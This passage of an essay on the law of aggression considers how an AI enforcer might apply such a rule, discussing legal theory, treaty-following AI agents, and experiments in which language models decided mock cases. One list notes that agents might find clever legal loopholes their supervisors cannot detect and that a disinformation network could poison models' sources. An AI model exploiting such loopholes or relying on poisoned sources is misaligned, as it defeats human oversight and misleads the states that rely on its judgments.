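This answers a defendant well, but it is less persuasive to the governments of Africa, Asia and Latin America that the tribunal's supporters want to recruit. Jackson told the Nuremberg judges that the law must also condemn aggression by other nations, "including those which sit here now in judgment". Germany, Slovenia and Costa Rica can say that they have tried to apply this principle, because they joined the tribunal and also sponsored the amendment that would let the International Criminal Court try such cases in future. Britain and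 France also joined the tribunal, but they had not ratified the Kampala amendments by the 2025 review, and they opposed widening the Court's jurisdiction over other countries.

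## How should a rule against aggression be written if an AI is to enforce it?

Every body that has judged aggression so far has depended on governments to vote, supply evidence or carry out its decisions. An AI enforcer would have the authority to find that a state had broken a rule against aggression and to act on that finding. No such system exists, so advice on writing a rule for one is largely inference. The best sources are legal theory, some general proposals for AI that upholds agreements, and experiments in which language models decided mock cases.

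### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules usually take more work to create than standards, because the drafters must settle the law in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because they leave the law to be settled case by case, so both the judge and everyone who wants to obey a standard have to work out what it requires.

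In a made-up example, a detailed rule on armed bands costs $100 million to negotiate, and a one-sentence standard costs $10 million. Each dispute costs $2 million in advice and hearings under the rule and $8 million under the standard. The rule costs $90 million more to write but saves $6 million per dispute, so it breaks even after 15 disputes. The standard is cheaper overall if there are 5 disputes ($50 million against $110 million), and the rule is cheaper if there are 40 ($180 million against $330 million).

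An AI enforcer would probably change this balance, because making disputes cheaper to judge favours standards. If AI cut the cost of a dispute to $0.5 million under the rule and $1 million under the standard, the rule would need 180 disputes to pay for itself. But AI might also make rules cheaper to draft. If the rule cost only $20 million to write, 20 disputes would be enough.

These sums leave out the harm from a wrong decision, which in a war could far outweigh any legal bill. They also leave out the effect on conduct. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply beforehand, which favours rules. An AI enforcer could reduce the advantage of rules by telling governments in advance whether it would treat a planned operation as aggression. This would help a cautious government, but a predatory one could keep adjusting its plan and asking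 again until a version passed.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The 1933 dispute between fixed and elastic definitions conflated the two, because the proposed fixed definition was also very short. A rule can be fixed in advance and still contain hundreds of exceptions. An AI might be able to apply such a rule in a crisis, though few foreign ministries could.

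The American international lawyer Thomas Franck found it surprising that states obey international law, since so little coercive authority supports it. In his 1988 article *Legitimacy in the International System*, he argued that they do so partly because clear rules are harder to evade. But a simple rule, which Franck called an "idiot" rule, can give absurd results that weaken respect for it. For example, a ban on armed soldiers crossing a border without permission would make a state an aggressor if its armed helicopter crew landed to rescue earthquake victims. A subtler "sophist" rule avoids this with exceptions, but governments will argue about the exceptions unless a judge they trust decides.

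The 1974 Definition requires subtle judgments, and there is no trusted body to make them. An AI enforcer might apply the Definition's exceptions more competently than the Security Council does, but governments would not necessarily trust the AI more than they trust the Council.

### Two proposals for AI that upholds agreements

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the more ambitious argument that AI able to do all the work humans can do would make it technically possible to set up an institution that upheld a constitution or treaty for millions of years. Computers can copy information without loss, so the AI systems running the institution need not change their aims from one generation to the next. To settle unclear wording, the institution could keep copies of the original systems and consult them about new cases. The paper does not argue that setting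 up such an institution would be wise.

The institution would also preserve mistakes. If states had given such an enforcer the 1933 definition, it would have had to treat India as the aggressor in Goa in 1961, however much opinion about colonial rule had changed. An amendment procedure would help, but someone would have to control it.

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, makes the more modest proposal that states agree by treaty to deploy only AI agents designed to follow instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. States may use such agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, for logistics, intelligence and military planning. If an official in Northland told an agent to send mortar shells to a militia in Southland, and the treaty forbade it, the agent would not comply. Northland's own systems would thus keep it from breaching the treaty, and no outside body would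 need to punish it.

The agents could settle unclear wording using the usual rules of treaty interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They would also consider the parties' later agreements and practice, and other relevant international law. If the meaning remained obscure or the result was absurd, they could consult the negotiating records.

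This method might not help an agent much with aggression. An agent that had read the delegates' conflicting 1974 statements about intent would know exactly how states disagreed, but would still have to choose between their positions.

Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore also suggest writing special definitions into the treaty and creating a human tribunal to settle what remains unclear. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases before real ones arose, and the agents could reason from its rulings. This seems the better option for aggression, though they warn that a tribunal may drift so far from what the parties wanted that the parties leave the treaty.

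A harder problem is whether an agent should interpret the rule as a neutral judge would or as a government's lawyer would. A judge looks for the best interpretation, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the client. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that states will want agents that behave at least partly like the lawyer. Two parties to the same treaty could then deploy agents that behave differently under it. The paper suggests that the parties might tolerate small differences, but even a small difference could matter a great deal in a dispute about force.

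The paper discusses several other objections:

- **Poisoned sources.** A state could flood the internet with false accounts of the law or of how states have applied it. Studies in 2025 found that a pro-Russian network was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and later tests found leading chatbots repeating its false stories at least a third of the time. Agents could rely only on authenticated records, but the parties would have to agree on what goes into them.
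- **Loopholes.** An agent that reasons well about law may also find clever excuses, and its human supervisors may not be able to tell a sound argument from a false one.
- **Verification.** A state could run other agents in a hidden data centre, or use agents that a private company nominally operates.

Using private companies would revive the problem of armed bands in a new form. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state should answer for the agents it deploys, because they depend completely on the state's computing power and the state can switch them off. That argument is weaker for a company that buys its own computers and merely shares the government's aims.

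### How language models decided two mock cases

Both proposals assume that an AI system can apply legal texts reliably. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested this by giving language models cases that other researchers had put to human judges.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal based on the trial of Momčilo Perišić, who had headed the Yugoslav army's general staff while it supported the Bosnian Serb army. The question was whether a person who aids such a force is guilty of its crimes only if the aid was "specifically directed" at those crimes. Spamann and Klöhn had designed the experiment and earlier tested 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. They varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal, and the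 precedent, which supported either conviction or acquittal.

Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. Much like the students, it followed precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. When the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it. Telling the model to take sympathy into account did not make it favour the sympathetic defendant.

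A precedent for acquittal made GPT-4o only about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold convictions, so it still upheld most of them. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards agreeing with the lower court. It also had to work from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full documents were too long for it.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an experiment by Klerman and Spamann with 61 federal judges to test rules against standards. A woman was severely injured in a car accident, and her damages for pain and similar losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Half the versions used Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. The others used South Dakota's standard, which selects the state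 with the "most significant relationship" to the case, and the designers took this to mean the state where both people had lived.

| Decision-maker | Share of decisions that matched the designers' answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

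GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The judges gave it more often under the rule than under the standard. They also seem to have disliked the cap, applying it in 31 per cent of cases when the designers' answers required it in 46 per cent. The gap was larger under the standard, which suggests that some judges used their discretion to give an injured woman full compensation.

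Consistency alone is not a good reason to trust an enforcer. GPT-4.1 gave the designers' answer every time under the standard and never under the rule, so it was wrong in half the cases, apparently because it always chose the state where the two people had lived.

GPT-5's perfect score is also hard to interpret. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, since the materials allow a judge to depart from the usual result for several reasons. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore have been lawful. If so, GPT-5 turned the standard into a rule by always resolving it the same way, which is different from applying it better than the judges did. An AI enforcer might do the same with words such as "substantial involvement".

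Mock cases also leave out most of what makes aggression hard to judge. The participants received undisputed findings of fact, while the judges in the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases spent much of their effort deciding what had happened. No government was trying to deceive the model, and its answer had no military consequences. Running one model repeatedly is also more like asking one judge many times than asking many judges.

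Other tests of models on unclear law give mixed results. Deeks and Hollis (2025) found that chatbots explained customary international law well, according to Posner and Saran. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 who should win invented legal disputes. Some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions, even with identical wording and randomness set to zero. Waldon and colleagues (2025) found that slight changes in wording could markedly change a model's legal answer. Newer models may be steadier, since GPT-5's results did not change when Posner and Saran altered their instructions. But a steady answer to an unclear question may only mean that the model always makes the same choice.

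### Three drafts of a clause on armed bands

Clause (g) of the 1974 Definition is a good place to test different wordings of a rule, because states never agreed on how much help to an armed band counts as aggression. Suppose the drafters want to hold a government responsible if and only if it knowingly makes a serious attack on another state possible. This goes further than the International Court of Justice did in the Nicaragua case. The drafts and cases below are invented.

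A fixed rule might read:

> A state commits aggression if it gives weapons, military training or transport to an armed group, and the group kills ten or more people in another state within twelve months.

A standard might read:

> A state commits aggression if it is substantially involved in a serious attack by an armed group on another state.

A presumption with stated rebuttals might read:

> If a state gives weapons, military training or transport to an armed group, and the group kills ten or more people in another state within twelve months, the enforcer shall presume that the supplying state committed aggression. The supplying state can rebut this by showing that it took reasonable care and had no reason to expect the attack, or that the other state's government agreed to the help. If the supplying state refuses to let inspectors examine its records and weapons stores, the presumption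 stands.

Now take three cases.

In the first case, Southland asks Northland for 500 rifles to arm village guards against bandits. Six months later the guards mutiny and kill 40 Southland soldiers. The rule should not classify Northland as an aggressor.

In the second case, Northland gives a militia $20 million and satellite images of a Southland town's defences, knowing that the militia plans to attack. The militia buys its own weapons, captures the town and kills 300 people. The rule should classify Northland as an aggressor.

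In the third case, a militia that Northland has never helped kills 60 people in Southland. Southland's secret service plants crates with Northland's army markings at the scene and forges delivery records. Northland should not count as an aggressor.

| Case | Fixed rule | Standard | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles for village guards | Aggression (wrong) | Probably not aggression (right) | Presumed, then rebutted by Southland's request (right) |
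| Money and satellite images | Not aggression (wrong) | Depends on the meaning of "substantially involved" | Does not arise (wrong) |
| Planted crates | Aggression, if the forgery works (wrong) | Aggression, if the forgery works (wrong) | Aggression, unless inspectors expose the forgery |

The fixed rule gives the wrong result in all three cases. The standard does better, but only because whoever decides the case fills in what the text leaves out. A judge who followed the majority in the Nicaragua case would probably clear Northland over the money and images, while one who agreed with Judge Schwebel's dissent might not. A language model would probably follow whichever reading was more common in its sources, and might do so every time.

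Extending the presumption to money and intelligence would give the right result in the second case, but a state whose relief money an armed group had stolen would then have to prove its innocence. The presumption also disadvantages governments with secrets. In the third case, Northland could clear itself by letting inspectors compare the serial numbers on the crates with its own records, but it might refuse because the same stores held weapons it wanted to hide.

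With that addition, a presumption still looks like the best starting point for an AI enforcer. The enforcer could check who had supplied what and when, and the accused state would know what it had to show in reply. Until the state replied, the enforcer should take only reversible measures, such as stopping arms deliveries and sending inspectors. A human tribunal should hear the rebuttal before any more serious action, and an automated finding should never by itself permit other states to use force.

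### Speed, consistency and the veto

An AI enforcer might compare satellite images, shipping records and intercepted messages within hours, whereas the League of Nations took eleven days to answer Finland's appeal in 1939. But planted evidence is hardest to expose in the first hours, so a fast enforcer could help a state that had staged an incident, as Soviet forces probably did at Mainila.

An AI enforcer with no allies to protect might treat similar cases alike, which the Security Council has not done. But it would also repeat its mistakes. If a government found a way to disguise its help to a militia, it could keep using that method, and so could every other government that learned of it.

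States could design the enforcer so that no permanent member of the Security Council had a veto over its findings. But to give it binding powers of its own over all UN members, they would have to amend the UN Charter, and each permanent member can block an amendment. Whoever trained the system, chose its sources and supplied its computers would also gain some control. A government might distrust a model built by its rival's companies as much as Litvinov distrusted capitalist judges in 1933.

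Better reasoning would not reveal facts that a government had managed to hide. Inspectors and witnesses could, but states would have to admit them.

A model could not settle disputes about values either. None of the three drafts says whether a state may arm people fighting colonial rule or foreign occupation, which the self-determination clause of 1974 also left unclear. A model could report what each government had said about this, but it could not show which was right. The experiments suggest another danger. Posner and Saran point out that human judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an injustice, and that a strictly formal machine may not. If a neighbour had sent troops into Rwanda in 1994 to stop the genocide, such a machine might have taken measures against that neighbour.

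An AI enforcer also needs either the consent of those it judges or enough power to act without it. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding minor disputes, with human judges reviewing the results, where the rules apply mechanically and most people agree that they should. Aggression cases are not minor, and the rules cannot be applied to them mechanically. Posner and Saran also doubt that politicians or voters would accept an AI judge they could not influence the way they influence courts through appointments. But if some governments can influence the AI, their rivals will have a reason to reject it.

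### Could a deliberately ambiguous text survive?

Algeria took the word "struggle" in the 1974 Definition to include war, and Canada did not. Both could accept the word because nobody had to act on either reading. An AI enforcing the Definition would have to choose one reading to decide whether to stop a shipment of rifles to a liberation movement.

The ambiguity might not last until the first case. Before signing, governments could test how the AI enforcer would apply the draft to a hundred invented cases. Delegates could then no longer go home with different accounts of what they had agreed. Some governments would refuse to sign, and the others would have to negotiate the disagreements that the ambiguous wording had let them avoid.

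One way to keep some ambiguity would be for every state to use its own treaty-following agents and instruct them to apply its own reading. Algeria's agents would ship the rifles and Canada's would not. The parties would then have different obligations under the same text.

It would be better to let states declare their readings when they sign, and to let the enforcer act only against conduct that is aggression under every declared reading. For example, if Northland's troops overstayed their agreement with Southland to protect Northland's citizens from riots, the Japanese and Mexican readings of 1974 could give different results. The enforcer would publish both and leave the decision to a human tribunal or to negotiation. If Northland instead conquered Southland to annex it, that would be aggression on either reading and the enforcer could proceed.

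This would preserve agreement on the clear cases, but the AI would not act in many others. States would also have to fix the list of interpretations when they sign and reject far-fetched ones. Otherwise a government could declare that its own wars were never aggression, which would recreate the veto.

### Where communities differ from states

An AI might also enforce a rule against aggression between smaller communities, such as self-governing towns or groups that live by different values under a common constitution. This would reduce some of the difficulties. People could each consent by choosing where to live, whereas no one can give individual consent on behalf of a whole country. A community without an army or state secrets might accept inspections that Northland would refuse. If the AI could physically stop an attack as it began, the victim would have less need to strike first or fight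 back.

Attacks would be harder to attribute to a community than to a state. A state has officials, so a court can ask whether they gave an order, but if twenty members of a loosely organised community raid a neighbour, it may be unclear whether anyone acted for the community. States left subversion, propaganda and economic pressure out of the 1974 Definition partly because they feared that a victim would respond with war. That reason weakens if the enforcer controls all serious force, and a small town that depends on a neighbour for water or electricity may need protection from pressure more than from invasion. But the objections about free speech and ordinary bargaining would remain, so the drafters would do better to put such pressure under a separate rule with milder remedies.

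The rule should also protect people from their own community. A constitution that covered only attacks on others, as the 1974 Definition does, could leave members of an abusive community unprotected and might even treat outsiders who helped them escape as aggressors. Each member would need a right to leave, which the enforcer would uphold against the community's leaders, and a way to contact the enforcer that those leaders could not block.
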